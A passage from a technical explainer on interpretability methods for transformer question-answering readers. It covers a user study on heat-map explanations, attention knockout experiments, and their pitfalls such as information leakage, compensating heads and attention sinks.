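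The groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. They were also no better at telling a reliable network from a less reliable one. Explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change for a different prediction, improved people's judgements. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps at 1.5 to 2.1 and the other explanations at 6.1 to 7.4.

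Despite the paper's title, none of these maps showed attention weights. The five methods included LIME and others that work from gradients or from changes to the image, and the network was not a transformer. Neither trust nor accuracy rose, so the study doesn't show that people trust heat maps too much. It suggests that highlighting parts of an input may not help people predict what a model will do, even if the highlighting is accurate. We don't yet know whether that holds for links between a question and a passage. Ye and colleagues' test on edited questions used a numerical threshold, not human readers.

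### Blocking links and measuring the answer

A stronger test than looking at a link is to block it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) calls this attention knockout. Cui and colleagues had masked whole blocks of a reader's matrices, but a knockout can target the links between two chosen positions in chosen layers. Applied to a reader, it would work like this:

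1. Run the reader normally and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose the links to test, such as those from the answer position to "villain" in layers 6 to 10.
3. Set their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does for later tokens.
4. Run the reader again and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

Unlike deleting "villain" from the passage, this leaves the text intact, and every other token can still attend to the word. Researchers can therefore test whether the answer position gets information from a passage directly or through the question tokens.

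The 2023 paper used knockout to study how language models complete a statement of fact from memory, which is close to answering a question without a retriever. It concludes that feed-forward networks in the lower layers first add related facts to the subject's vector, and that attention then extracts the requested one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention layers also play an important part. That study blocked the output of whole modules rather than single links, so it shows which layers matter but not which tokens they draw on.

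Studies of retrieval heads in question answering apply the same logic to whole heads. Vast and colleagues applied it to attention links in re-rankers by preventing [CLS] from attending to other tokens.

A large drop in the answer's probability is better evidence than a large attention weight, but a small drop is hard to interpret because information may have passed between the two positions before the blocked layers. The 2023 paper calls this "information leakage". Information may also travel through a third token. According to the paper, the aim was to find critical links, and a link is critical if removing it hurts the answer, even if some information leaks past the block.

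Other heads can also compensate for a blocked one. Suppose two heads both carry "Sauron" to the answer position, and either one is enough. Blocking either head alone lowers the answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.69, but blocking both lowers it to 0.10. Testing one head at a time would make both look unimportant. Lin and colleagues observed something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where masking the active copying heads led other heads to take over the copying. Testing every pair would catch the simplest cases, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs.

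The opposite error is also possible, because blocking a link can damage the model without removing any relevant information. When the link from "guy" to "villain" is blocked in the earlier three-token example, the softmax raises the other two weights from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. The head then passes later layers a vector that it would not otherwise have produced for this text.

This can be serious when the blocked token is an attention sink. In the earlier example, a head with 95% of its weight on the sink adds a vector of length 0.195 at most. With the sink blocked, it adds one of length 2.0, at least ten times as long. The system might then fail to produce the answer, even though the first token contained no information about it.

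Blocking other attention links of similar weight shows how much damage blocking does in general. A more specific control replaces the information instead of removing it. The attention weights stay the same, but the value vectors on the tested links come from a run on a second passage, identical except for the villain's name. If the system then answers with the new name, the links carried the name itself, because general damage would be unlikely to produce that answer.
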